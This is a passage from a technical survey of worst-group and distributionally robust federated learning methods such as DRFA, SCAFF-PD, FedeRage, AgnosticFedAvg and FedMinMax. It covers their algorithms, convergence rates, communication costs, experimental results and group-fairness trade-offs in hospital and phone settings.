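Mohri and colleagues update the weights differently. Their server adds s × loss to each weight, then picks the set of weights closest to the result that are non-negative and sum to 1. With the same numbers, this gives weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.8. This rule can set a client's weight to exactly zero, which the exponentiated rule never does.

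The server has to change the weights in small steps. Suppose that each round, the server in the two-client example gave all the weight to the client with the higher loss, and that client took one training step of size 0.1. From w = 9, the model would move to 8.1 and 7.3, jump to 9.7 when client 2 had the higher loss, and then keep cycling between about 7.1 and 9.7. With exponentiated weight updates of step size 0.01, the model dips to about 6.8 after ten steps and then spirals in to the right answer, 7.5, but with a step size of 0.02 it never settles. Mohri and colleagues' algorithm returns the average of the models from all rounds, which evens out such swings.

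That algorithm updates both w and λ at every training step, so 10,000 steps require 10,000 exchanges with the server. With convex losses, the gap between its worst-case loss and the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. It also worked on neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. On photos of three kinds of clothing, it raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest kind, from 71.2% to 74.5% and overall accuracy from 81.8% to 82.3%, although the shirt figures varied by six to eight points between runs.

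### Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging, line by line

*Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021) reduces the number of exchanges by letting clients take several local steps between updates of λ. In each round of its algorithm, DRFA, m of the N clients train for τ steps.

1. The server draws m clients at random, with probabilities given by λ.
2. The server also draws a random step number t′ between 1 and τ, and sends it to those clients with the model.
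3. Each client takes τ training steps on its own data and keeps a copy of its model as it stood after step t′.
4. Each client returns its final model and the copy.
5. The server averages the final models to get the new shared model, and averages the copies to get a snapshot.
6. The server draws m clients again, this time with equal probabilities, and sends them the snapshot.
7. Each of these clients measures the snapshot's loss on a small batch of its records and returns that one number.
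8. The server multiplies each reported loss by N/m, counts zero for every client it didn't ask, and updates λ with a step proportional to τ.

Step 5 uses unweighted averages because the clients were already drawn according to λ. A client with a weight of 0.50 supplies about half of the draws, so weighting its model by 0.50 as well would count λ twice. Step 6 draws clients without using λ because a client whose weight had fallen to zero would otherwise never report another loss, and the server couldn't detect it if the model later performed very badly for that client. The factor N/m compensates for the clients that weren't drawn, so the estimate is correct on average.

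The server uses the snapshot to estimate losses it doesn't see during local training. If clients contacted the server at every step, it would update λ using the losses after each one. Suppose a client's losses over four steps would have been 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 2.6. Multiplying only the final loss by four gives 1.6. Multiplying the loss at a random step by four gives 4.0, 2.8, 2.0 or 1.6, which average 2.6. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, and Deng and colleagues note that its variance grows with τ², which limits how many local steps are worth taking.

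Deng and colleagues also analyse a simpler method that uses no snapshot and instead measures every client's loss on the current shared model once per round. They prove that it converges when the objective includes a suitable penalty on λ and the model's loss either is strongly convex or satisfies a weaker condition with a similar effect.

### What the rates promise

For convex losses, DRFA's error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(3/8), and the number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to T^(3/4). Deng and colleagues present this as trading some accuracy for fewer rounds. Ignoring constants, DRFA would take 1,000 rounds to run 10,000 steps and reach an error of 0.032, while the original algorithm would take 10,000 rounds and reach 0.01.

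The trade looks less attractive if both methods have to reach the same error. To get to 0.01, DRFA would need about 215,000 steps, which would take 10,000 rounds, as many as the original algorithm. Measured in rounds, the two guarantees are the same. Both are upper bounds, so DRFA may do better in practice, but the evidence that it saves communication comes from experiments.

For neural networks, the guarantee is much weaker. It bounds how far training is from a point where it stops making progress, and this bound shrinks only as 1/T^(1/8), where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

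The main experiment gave each of ten devices one type of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small product photos. Deng and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier and measured the rounds and time each method needed to reach 50% accuracy on the worst device. DRFA needed fewer rounds and less time than the original algorithm or the q-fair method, and FedAvg had not reached the target after 300 rounds. DRFA's overall accuracy was about as good as FedAvg's during the first 100 rounds. Taking 15 local steps instead of 5 required more computation but fewer rounds. This is decent evidence for the saving in rounds, though the problem was tiny, the split extreme and the target low.

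DRFA relies on the losses that clients report. If client 3 in the weight example reported 3.2 instead of 1.2, the exponentiated update would give it 88% of the weight, whether the cause was a bug, a mislabelled batch or an attack. Deng and colleagues suggest a penalty on λ as a defence.

### Taking client drift out of the game

Local steps bring back client drift, which distorts λ as well as the model. Suppose the two clients each take five local steps of size 0.1 per round, and the server measures losses on the shared model. The weights can settle only when the two losses are equal, so the model still ends up at w = 7.5. But the weights are then (0.45, 0.55) instead of (0.75, 0.25), because λ must offset the drift. These weights would mislead anyone using them to find out which hospital is harder for the model to fit.

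Equal losses determine the model when it has one parameter, but with millions of parameters, many models give the clients equal losses, and drift can lead training to a poor one. Sun and Wei (2022), in *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning*, analysed a general version of the game in which every client keeps its own copy of both players' variables. They showed that with a fixed step size and more than one local step, training generally settles away from the true solution, even without sampling noise. Their fix works like SCAFFOLD's, except that all clients send fresh slopes at the shared model before each round of local steps. The error then falls by a constant factor every round, which is called linear convergence. However, the proof needs an objective that curves in both variables, and the plain weighted loss is a straight line in λ.

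*SCAFF-PD* (Yu, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2023) applies SCAFFOLD's correction to the robust objective and is aimed at small networks of reliable clients, such as hospitals. At the start of each round, every client sends the server its loss and the slope of that loss at the shared model. The server updates λ from the losses, averages the slopes with the new weights, and sends that average back. Each client then uses the average to correct its local training. In the two-client example, this correction keeps both clients at the worst-case solution, w = 7.5.

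The λ update also extrapolates from the recent change in each client's loss. If a client's loss fell from 1.2 to 1.0 since the last round, the server can act as if it were already 0.8, which reduces the swings caused by reacting late. The server updates λ because no client knows the others' losses. Changing the penalty and limits on λ lets the same algorithm handle several of the objectives between the average and the worst client. With strongly convex losses and exact gradients, the squared distance to the solution falls at a rate of 1/R² after R rounds, and convergence is linear if the penalty is also strongly convex. With noisy gradients, the guaranteed rate drops to 1/R. For neural networks, Yu and colleagues first train with an ordinary method such as FedAvg, then use SCAFF-PD to fine-tune a convex approximation of the network, so their guarantees cover only the fine-tuning.

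*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization* (Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis, 2025) keeps DRFA's sampling and snapshot but changes the local training. Its method, DRDM, borrows its correction from the earlier method FedDyn. Each client minimises its own loss, minus a stored slope times w, plus a penalty for moving away from the shared model. The client updates the stored slope after each round, and the server keeps a running total of the corrections.

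The problem with this combination is that DRDM uses λ only to decide which clients train, while FedDyn's correction gives every client equal weight in the long run. In the two-client example, suppose the model is at w = 9, the best value for the plain average, with stored slopes of 9 and −9. Whichever client trains returns 9, so the model stays there under any λ. At the worst-case solution, w = 7.5, the server's correction would push the model back towards 9. The proof doesn't rule this out. One term in its error bound is proportional to the learning rate times τ², and with Krouka and colleagues' settings, that term stays constant however long training lasts. Their stated rate of 1/T^(3/8) therefore doesn't follow.

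DRDM nevertheless did far better than competing methods in the experiments. The table gives results for a small neural network on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, averaged over ten runs. Thirty clients held very different mixes of characters, and 20 of them trained in each round. Each cell shows average accuracy and then the worst client's accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Clients of equal size | Clients of very unequal size |
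|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.1 / 68.4 | 78.9 / 58.0 |
| DRFA | 85.3 / 74.8 | 78.9 / 61.4 |
| SCAFFOLD | 87.5 / 75.2 | 81.0 / 62.6 |
| SCAFF-PD | 85.6 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 72.7 |
| DRDM | 95.4 / 91.6 | 93.3 / 86.8 |

DRDM's average is also eight to ten points above the next best, which suggests that it trained faster or better for everyone. Krouka and colleagues didn't test FedDyn alone, so their results don't show whether DRDM's worst-case part helped. Comparisons between methods that differ mainly in their objective are more informative. On the worst client, DRFA beat FedAvg by 6.4 and 3.4 points, and SCAFF-PD beat SCAFFOLD by 3.0 and 10.0. Among the corrected methods, the case for SCAFF-PD is stronger, because its theory holds up and its gains come from a comparison where the objective is the main difference.

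In the same paper, DRDM needed 48 rounds to reach 85% on the worst client with 5 local steps per round, and 25 rounds with 30. The larger number of steps reduced the rounds but increased the computing, from 240 local steps in total to 750. Krouka and colleagues calculated that 25 to 30 local steps per round use the least energy when a device has a poor connection, and 15 or fewer when the connection is good.

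### When the server does not know who will turn up

DRFA and SCAFF-PD both assume that the server can choose which clients participate, which it can't do with phones. Rahimi and Kalogerias designed FedeRage for this case. They use "agnostic" to mean that the server doesn't know the participation probabilities, whereas Mohri and colleagues use it to mean that the server doesn't know the target mixture.

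Under plain averaging, a client's weight depends on how often it takes part and, when the number of arrivals varies, on the size of the rounds it joins. The weight is the client's average share of a round, counting zero for rounds it misses. For example, if a phone joins every round and the rounds alternate between 2 phones and 10, its share alternates between 1/2 and 1/10, so its weight is 0.3. A phone that trains at quiet hours therefore counts for more than one that trains equally often at busy hours.

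FedeRage keeps the averaging and changes what each client minimises. The new objective is (1 − γ) times the average loss plus γ times the superquantile, the average over the worst fraction α. It applies to small batches of records, not to whole clients, and γ runs from 0 for the plain average to 1 for the superquantile alone. In practice, each client carries one extra number, β, an estimate of the loss that only the worst fraction α of batches exceed. A training step then has this much force:

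(1 − γ) + γ/α if the batch's loss is at least β, and 1 − γ otherwise

With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a batch whose loss exceeds the threshold β gets weight 5.5, and any other batch gets 0.5. If a tenth of the batches exceed β, the average weight is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The client raises β after such a batch by nine times the amount it lowers β after any other, so β settles where about a tenth of the batches exceed it. The server averages the clients' β values along with their models and sends out both averages, so a phone that trains only once needs no history of its own.

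The larger of those two factors, κ = (1 − γ) + γ/α, also slows the method's guaranteed convergence. Rahimi and Kalogerias proved that, for convex losses, the error bound after T rounds is proportional to κ/√T, compared with 1/√T for plain averaging. With κ = 5.5, training would need about 30 times as many rounds to reach the same bound. That is a worst-case figure, and in their experiments FedeRage reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds than the other methods.

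κ limits the protection too. No batch can count for more than κ times its share under plain averaging. Clients that plain averaging counts for 5% each could rise to 27.5%, but only if their losses are high, since the method doesn't react to rarity as such.

Rahimi and Kalogerias tested FedeRage on three image sets. Each of the 30 clients held at most two classes, and three clients trained per round for 10,000 rounds. In the skewed version, the three clients with the rarest classes seldom took part. The figures are test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. FedProx stayed within one percentage point of FedAvg throughout.

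| Images, availability | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | FedeRage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, even | 79.5 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Handwritten digits, skewed | 78.2 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Clothing, even | 75.1 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Clothing, skewed | 61.8 | 77.4 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, even | 51.4 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, skewed | 50.6 | 50.6 | 56.3 |

The clothing results are the strongest evidence for FedeRage. When availability was skewed, FedAvg lost 13 points and SCAFFOLD lost 7, while FedeRage lost none. FedeRage also stayed accurate on the three clients that seldom trained, where SCAFFOLD did much worse. But none of the rival methods changes the objective, so the comparison doesn't show whether FedeRage is better than DRFA or Δ-FL. The theory also assumes that the pattern of arrivals is the same in every round, which isn't true of phones that charge overnight in different time zones.

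### What each method costs

The table compares the methods by what one client uploads in a round in which it trains.

| Method | Who has to take part | Exchanges | Upload per training client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Any sample | One per round | One model |
| Original agnostic algorithm | Clients of the server's choosing, at every step | One per training step | One slope and one loss |
| DRFA | A sample drawn by λ, then a uniform one | Two per round | Two models, plus a loss if asked |
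| SCAFF-PD | Every client | Two per round | One slope, one update and one loss |
| DRDM | As for DRFA | Two per round | Two models, plus a loss if asked |
| FedeRage | Whoever turns up | One per round | One model and one number |

A slope has as many entries as the model, so for a model with 10 million parameters each slope occupies 40 MB. Over 10,000 training steps, the original agnostic algorithm would have each hospital upload 400 GB, one slope per step. With rounds of ten steps and every hospital training in every round, each hospital would upload 80 GB under DRFA or SCAFF-PD and 40 GB under FedAvg or FedeRage. DRFA and SCAFF-PD upload a fifth as much as the original algorithm, rather than a tenth, because they send twice as much per round as FedAvg or FedeRage.

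For ten hospitals, SCAFF-PD is the natural choice because all ten can answer in every round, and the server can measure every loss exactly instead of estimating them from a sample. At that size, the random draws in DRFA only add noise, and a server could drop them and weight the hospitals' models by λ directly. The main drawback of SCAFF-PD is privacy. Each hospital sends a slope from a single step, the kind of update that reconstruction attacks work best on, especially if the hospital computes it on a small batch. Yu and colleagues describe the method as compatible with secure aggregation, which could hide the slopes because the server needs only their weighted sum. As they write the algorithm, though, the server still sees each hospital's loss. The algorithm also waits for every hospital, so a network would have to decide what to do when one hospital's computers are down.

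If DRFA ran on a million phones and measured losses on 1,000 of them per round, it would multiply each loss by 1,000 and count zero for the other 999,000, so λ would mostly reflect which phones it had sampled last. FedeRage avoids this problem, works with secure aggregation and adds almost nothing to the upload. Δ-FL also works without a weight per phone, but it has to recruit extra phones, estimate a loss cut-off privately and discard the phones below it. FedeRage can't favour a group the developers choose, such as the owners of cheap phones, unless that group's batches happen to have high losses. To do that, the server needs weights on a few named groups instead of individual phones, as in AgnosticFedAvg.

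## Which groups to protect: devices, regions or patient populations

Worst-group training can only protect the groups that its developers define. A keyboard project that groups users by region can give more weight to Argentina, but not to people who write in dialect and live in every region. In a hospital network, the site is the obvious group, but a model can perform poorly for the same kind of patient at every site while each site's average looks good.

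### Regions and kinds of text instead of single phones

A single phone makes a poor group because it holds so little data. The learning bound for agnostic federated learning gets looser as the smallest client's sample shrinks, and Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* that a typical phone holds a few hundred examples. Their keyboard experiment at Google processed about 141 million sentences from 1.5 million phones, or roughly 94 per phone. Divided among three regions, those sentences average 47 million per region.

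One way to form the groups to protect is to divide the data, for example into messages, emails and documents, so a phone can hold text from several groups. Another is to divide the phones, for example by country, so each phone belongs to exactly one group.

A guarantee for the groups also covers each phone, provided the phone's data is a mixture of the groups' data. If the groups are countries, this requires every phone in Argentina to have the same distribution, which can't be literally true. The guarantee then covers only the average Argentine user, and the model could still perform much worse for an Argentine who types mostly legal Spanish.

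### How AgnosticFedAvg weights the groups

Ro and colleagues' algorithm, AgnosticFedAvg, keeps one weight λ per group on the server and needs only one exchange per round.

1. The server divides each group's weight by the average number of examples that the group supplied per round in recent rounds. The results, one per group, form the scaling vector α. The server sends it with the model to a random sample of phones.
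2. Each phone counts its examples in each group and measures the model's loss on them before any training.
3. The phone multiplies each count by that group's α and adds up the products. The total, β, is the phone's weight in the average.
4. The phone trains for several steps, with each example scaled by its group's α, and returns its model, β, the losses and the counts.
5. The server averages the models using the β values. It then applies an exponentiated update to λ, using each group's average loss.

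Suppose two regions each have a weight of 0.5, and recent rounds included 9,000 sentences from the first and 1,000 from the second. Then α is 0.5/9,000 for the first region and 0.5/1,000 for the second. A phone with 20 sentences has a β of 0.0011 in the first region and 0.01 in the second, so it counts nine times as much in the second. Over a round, each region supplies about half of the total β.

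The server needs only totals for each region, so the phones can send everything through secure aggregation without revealing to the server which region they are in. However, if a round includes only one phone from a region, that region's total is that phone's own loss. Each phone sends four extra numbers per group, or 12 for three regions.

If a round includes no examples from a group, the server counts that group's loss as zero, so its weight falls relative to the others. This puts groups that are rarely included at a disadvantage. If the other groups have a loss of 4, which is typical for a next-word model, and the step size is 0.005, a group loses about 2% of its relative weight in each round it misses, and about half after 35 missed rounds.

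### The Spanish keyboard experiment

Ro and colleagues ran AgnosticFedAvg on real phones to train a next-word model for a Spanish keyboard. The groups were the United States, Argentina and a subset of other Latin American countries. Training took 3,000 rounds, with 500 phones in each. They compared the model with one trained by FedAvg on all the data and another trained by FedAvg on Argentine phones only. Each cell below gives perplexity (lower is better), then the percentage of words predicted correctly.

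| Region | FedAvg, all phones | FedAvg, Argentina only | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 56.0 / 11.9 | 55.0 / 12.1 | 53.4 / 12.3 |
| Latin American subset | 50.5 / 11.3 | 62.2 / 10.2 | 60.6 / 10.2 |
| United States | 44.2 / 10.5 | 52.8 / 9.5 | 52.2 / 9.6 |

Argentina had the highest perplexity under FedAvg, and AgnosticFedAvg lowered it from 56.0 to 53.4. But perplexity rose from 50.5 to 60.6 in the Latin American subset and from 44.2 to 52.2 in the United States. The highest perplexity in any region therefore rose from 56.0 to 60.6, although the method is designed to lower it. Ro and colleagues don't discuss this rise. They present the result as a gain for Argentina that raised perplexity in the other regions less than training on Argentina alone did.

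An exact solution couldn't have a higher worst-group training loss than FedAvg's model. Once the Latin American subset became the worst group, the server should have shifted weight to it. The AgnosticFedAvg results closely resemble those of the Argentina-only model, which suggests that most of the weight was still on Argentina.

The weights may have lagged behind the losses. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so perplexities of 60.6 and 53.4 correspond to losses of 4.10 and 3.98. With a step size of 0.005, which Ro and colleagues used in another experiment, a gap that small would take about 1,100 rounds to halve Argentina's weight relative to the Latin American subset's. If Argentina gained a large weight early, 3,000 rounds may have been too few to undo it.

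The losses that set the weights may also have differed from the perplexities in the table. The server averages the loss per example, while perplexity is measured per word. If an example is a whole sentence and Argentines type longer sentences, Argentina could still have the highest loss per example after its perplexity had fallen below the others'. The three regions' final weights would help decide between these explanations, but Ro and colleagues don't report them.

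The choice of measure matters here as much as the choice of groups. Under FedAvg, Argentina had the highest perplexity but also the highest accuracy. A developer who ranked regions by accuracy would have protected the United States, where AgnosticFedAvg lowered accuracy from 10.5% to 9.6%.

### Forum posts and handwriting

Two simulations gave better results. The first used posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, grouped into questions and answers, so one user could contribute to both groups. The second used the EMNIST handwriting data, with writers grouped into 500 high-school students and 2,900 census field staff. Each cell gives the harder group first, and the figures are averages over three runs.

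| Experiment | FedAvg, all data | FedAvg, harder group only | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers / questions, perplexity | 53.1 / 43.4 | 52.9 / 64.2 | 51.9 / 52.7 |
| Answers / questions, accuracy | 24.5% / 27.5% | 24.9% / 21.2% | 25.1% / 23.5% |
| Students / census staff, accuracy | 82.6% / 86.3% | 88.2% / 75.1% | 85.7% / 84.9% |

On handwriting, AgnosticFedAvg raised the lowest accuracy from 82.6% to 84.9% but lowered accuracy for the census writers by 1.4 points. On the forum posts, it lowered the highest perplexity by only 0.4, about as much as results varied between runs. Perplexity on questions rose by 9.3, and the lowest accuracy fell from 24.5% to 23.5%. AgnosticFedAvg still beat the answers-only model on answers, so training on questions as well evidently helps predict answers.

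The algorithm also correctly solved a toy problem with five groups of points on 50 clients, so the basic design seems sound. The main evidence that it helps the worst group on realistic tasks is the handwriting result.

### What phone companies do instead

Google has since trained separate models for separate countries. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists next-word models for Spanish in Spain, Mexico and Argentina, each trained only on phones from that country, and describes no worst-group weighting. In a live test, the Argentine model was 3.5% more accurate than the one it replaced. Separate models avoid the trade-off in the keyboard experiment, since improving the Argentine model doesn't make the Mexican one less accurate. But these models were trained on large populations, with at least 6,500 phones in each round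 and an estimated 800,000 or so in the smallest population.

No research paper since 2021 appears to report a worst-group method in production on phones. Companies can change how they train a model without publishing the change, so this is only weak evidence that nobody uses such a method.

Researchers have also grouped phones by how expensive or advanced they are, the difference in Mohri and colleagues' original example. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026) covers more than 50,000 devices and 178 smartphone models on a mobile operator's network. People with different tiers of phone moved differently, and a model trained on an unbalanced mix of tiers performed worse for some tiers even when its overall accuracy looked competitive. Balancing the training clients by tier improved fairness between tiers by 34%, with no meaningful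 loss of accuracy. When the server didn't know the tiers, FedProx improved fairness by 21%. The data covers only 14 days in one city in a wealthy European country. Balancing is also a simpler remedy than worst-group training.

### A patient population spread over every hospital

*FairFedMed* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, distinguishes site fairness, meaning similar performance at every institution, from group fairness, meaning similar performance for every demographic group. The table uses invented numbers to show how a model can have site fairness without group fairness.

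| Hospital | Patients aged 80 or over | Errors, under 80 | Errors, 80 or over | Errors, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| B | 8% | 6% | 32% | 8.1% |
| C | 12% | 4% | 29% | 7.0% |

The model makes errors on about 30% of patients over 80 at every hospital, but a report by site would not show this. It would show only three averages within about one percentage point of each other. Worst-site training would raise the weight of Hospital B, which has the smallest share of patients over 80. If B had all the weight, these patients would count for 8% of the objective, down from 10% when the hospitals count equally. No choice of site weights can raise their share above 12%.

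Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) proved in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that, in general, worst-site training is equivalent to worst-population training restricted to the population weights that some choice of λ can produce. In the example, the weight of the over-80s is 0.10λ_A + 0.08λ_B + 0.12λ_C. The restriction disappears if each population has a site that treats nobody else, as a children's hospital does for children. The proof assumes that patients of a given population have the same distribution at every hospital.

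Reweighting sites barely changes a group's share of the total weight when the sites have nearly identical populations. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) splits a set of census records among five clients, and Black women make up between 4.4% and 4.9% of each client's data. Their share of the total weight stays in that range however the clients are weighted.

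### Weights on populations instead of sites

FedMinMax, by Papadaki and colleagues, assigns its weights to patient populations. The server sends each hospital the model and a multiplier for every population, equal to the population's weight divided by its share of all records. Each hospital takes one gradient step on all its data, using the multipliers, and returns its model and its loss on each population. The server averages the models, combines the losses across hospitals and raises the weights of the populations with the highest losses. A hospital can take part even if it has no patients from some populations.

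Because each hospital takes only one step per round, FedMinMax produces exactly the model that the same procedure would produce on pooled data. However, every hospital must take part in every step and exchange the whole model each time.

Papadaki and colleagues tested it on the census income data that Mohri and colleagues had used for AFL. They gave 40 clients the same mix of four groups and measured the loss on each group.

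| Group | FedAvg | Worst client (AFL) | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men earning up to $50,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Men earning more | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Women earning up to $50,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Women earning more | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.35 |

AFL barely differed from FedAvg because all the clients were alike. When each client instead held only one group, AFL's losses matched FedMinMax's, as the proof implies. Compared with FedAvg, FedMinMax cut the highest group loss from 1.12 to 0.45 but raised the loss for lower-earning women fivefold. For higher-earning women, the probability the model typically gave the true outcome rose from 33% under FedAvg to 71% under FedMinMax. For lower-earning women, that probability fell from 92% to 66%.

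These groups depend partly on the outcome, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain. Much of the gain probably comes from correcting the imbalance between low and high earners. In another test, Papadaki and colleagues predicted employment and used nine racial categories as the groups. FedMinMax lowered the highest loss only from 0.556 to 0.545. The model was simple, and weighting by race alone may have left little room for improvement.

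If different scanners or labelling rules make data from the same population differ between hospitals, one weight per population may be too coarse. Developers could instead give each population at each hospital its own weight, but then some weights are based on very few records. In a photo-classification task with 40 clients, separate weights gave a worst-group loss of 0.381, compared with 0.351 for shared weights. With 10 clients, the difference was only 0.006. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) also weights groups separately on each client. Its method reached 72% accuracy on the worst group in a test on coloured digits, but the test gave each of the ten clients enough examples of every group.

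### What clients have to record and disclose

FedMinMax requires every hospital to record each patient's population using shared categories. This is easy for age and sex but harder for ethnicity, and for severity the hospitals would have to agree on a score. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists privacy rules and people's reluctance to disclose as common reasons for gaps in demographic data. Some methods use a proxy instead, such as where someone lives.

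*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) addresses datasets where only some records have a group label. It trains the model against the worst plausible assignment of the missing labels, given each group's known share of the population. The method assumes that labels are missing completely at random, which would not be true at a hospital that fails to record ethnicity mostly for emergency patients.

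FedMinMax also has hospitals disclose more than FedAvg does, because they send a loss for every population in every round. If a hospital has only one patient in a population, it sends that patient's own loss, which is the quantity membership inference uses. Secure aggregation could hide each hospital's figures, because the server needs only the total loss and count for each population across hospitals. With three or four hospitals, though, a total still reveals a lot.

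Companies that train models on users' phones usually don't know the users' demographic groups and can't easily ask. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, designed a way to measure gaps between groups without learning who belongs to which. Each phone reports its owner's true group only some of the time (73% with two groups and ε = 1). A phone that reports the wrong group replaces its performance score with zero. Every phone also randomises the score before sending it, and the errors average out over many phones.

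Measuring a gap to within one percentage point with 99% probability requires an ε of 1.86 with 10 million phones and 6.3 with one million. Errors grow quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of clients, so the method suits large groups in very large deployments. It only detects a gap, and the developers still have to decide how to train the next model.

### When the disadvantaged group is the wrong one to name

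A gap in a model's performance between men and women doesn't mean that training should reweight the data by sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Other researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as a shortcut for predicting disease, and that men and women had them at different rates.

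Alloula and colleagues simulated this situation on pooled data in four tasks, including one with chest X-rays. The shortcut gave the right answer for 95% of one group and 80% of the other in the training data, but was useless in the test data. They trained models with two reweighting methods, one of which was the pooled-data version of worst-group training. The table gives the accuracy for the worse-off group, averaged over the tasks and both methods.

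| Groups named in training | Accuracy for the worse-off group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| The two groups with the gap | 69.4% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
| Combinations of shortcut and outcome | 77.9% |

Specifying the disadvantaged group for training did no better than specifying random groups. No matter how training weights the two groups, between 80% and 95% of the records still follow the shortcut, just as the over-80s had between 8% and 12% of the weight in the hospital example. Grouping by shortcut and outcome lets training raise the weight of the patients for whom the shortcut fails. Mislabelling up to 10% of these groups or dividing them more finely did little harm.

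A hospital network has reason to record equipment and devices as well as demographics, and to look for the cause of a performance gap before choosing which groups to protect. Even then, protecting the chosen groups can shift the problem to another group. In tests on medical images in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023), one method greatly improved results for a disadvantaged subgroup, but a different subgroup then had the worst results.

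### Groups that nobody has named

Some methods don't need group labels. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) pools the losses on individual records across all clients and minimises their superquantile, which is the average loss over the worst fraction θ of records, plus a small weight on the overall average. If θ is 0.2, no group that makes up at least a fifth of the records can have a higher average loss than the worst fifth. This holds even for groups defined after training, provided that new patients resemble those in the training data.

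As in FedeRage, clients train on batches and adjust a shared loss threshold along with the model, but they compare the threshold with the loss of each record instead of the batch. With θ = 0.1 and a tenth of the objective on the average, a record above the threshold counts 91 times as much as one below it. All the hospitals use the same threshold, so a hospital with many badly served patients contributes more of the heavily weighted records. The guarantee would be weaker if each hospital protected its own worst tenth instead.

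However, the worst records include people whose outcomes no model could have predicted. Suppose that all patients look the same to the model and 10% of them die. Ordinary training gives everyone a 10% risk of death. With the superquantile, the best prediction is 0.1/θ, so θ = 0.5 gives everyone a 20% risk. At θ = 0.2 or below, the model gives everyone a 50% risk and is useless. The over-80s in the invented hospitals are 10% of patients, so covering them would require θ = 0.1. A real model can tell patients apart, so the effect would be milder, but Papadaki and colleagues found that when θ was small, the worst-group loss came close to that of a model that treats all outcomes as equally likely.

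Tests of the method used four datasets, including death records from 11 American hospitals. It matched methods that train on pooled data and generally had a lower worst-group loss than FedAvg and AFL. Taking 5 or 10 local steps instead of one raised the worst-group loss when θ was small. However, the "worst group" in these tests was the set of test records with the highest losses. The results therefore show that the method lowers the loss it minimises, but not whether it would help older patients or any other recognisable population.

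*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns hidden groups from data, then checks its results on named demographic groups that are not used in training. A hospital network could do the same check by having each site measure the trained model's loss on its own patients over 80 and combining the totals with secure aggregation.

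## Protecting new clients and clients with little data

A hospital network can check how well its model performs on patients over 80 at its own sites, but not at a hospital that joins next year. Worst-group training has the same limit because, however developers define the groups, it only changes how much each existing record counts. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training clients' data distributions, as estimated from their samples.

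That leaves out a hospital with a scanner that no training hospital had, a phone whose owner types in a language missing from the training data, and a site that changes after training, for instance by adopting new diagnostic codes. It also leaves out a site in the network whose few records happen to misrepresent its patients. More records would help that site, but Dockès and colleagues warn that more data from the same sources can't correct a systematic difference between those sources and the patients the model will serve.

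### The extra term for an outside client

Mohri and colleagues extended their learning bound to a target distribution that is not a mixture of the clients. The bound keeps its earlier terms and gains one more:

M × (ℓ1 distance from the target to the nearest mixture in Λ)

M is again the largest possible loss. The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over every possible record, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that have no records in common. Suppose a tenth of a new hospital's patients have a kind of record that no training hospital produces, and the rest match one of the mixtures. The distance is then 0.2, and the bound rises by 0.2 for a loss between 0 and 1.

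The extra term is useless for a new scanner. If the new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, and the old scanners could not have produced any of those images, the distance is 2 and the extra term is twice the largest possible loss. The distance would also be 2 if the new scanner produced pure static.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one into the other. Suppose four patients have haemoglobin values of 11, 12, 13 and 14 g/dL, and a new analyser measures the same patients at 11.5, 12.5, 13.5 and 14.5. Each value moves by 0.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. The ℓ1 distance is 2, because no value appears in both lists.

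If the 14 becomes 16 and the other three values stay the same, the distance is also 0.5, since a quarter of the values move by 2. A common variant takes the square root of the average squared movement. It gives 0.5 for the new analyser and 1 for the single changed patient, so one large change adds more distance than many small ones with the same total.

A ball of radius r around a hospital's records contains every distribution within distance r of them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) is a tutorial on training a model to do well under the worst distribution in such a ball.

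The meaning of a radius depends on the units. If a record holds haemoglobin in g/dL and age in years, one year counts as much as 1 g/dL, so developers should first put the values on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. Outcomes need a scale too. *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses a distance with a separate weight for changes in the outcome. With a high weight, the ball mostly contains changes in the inputs, such as those a new scanner causes, while a low weight also lets in changes in the labels, such as those a different ferritin cut-off causes.

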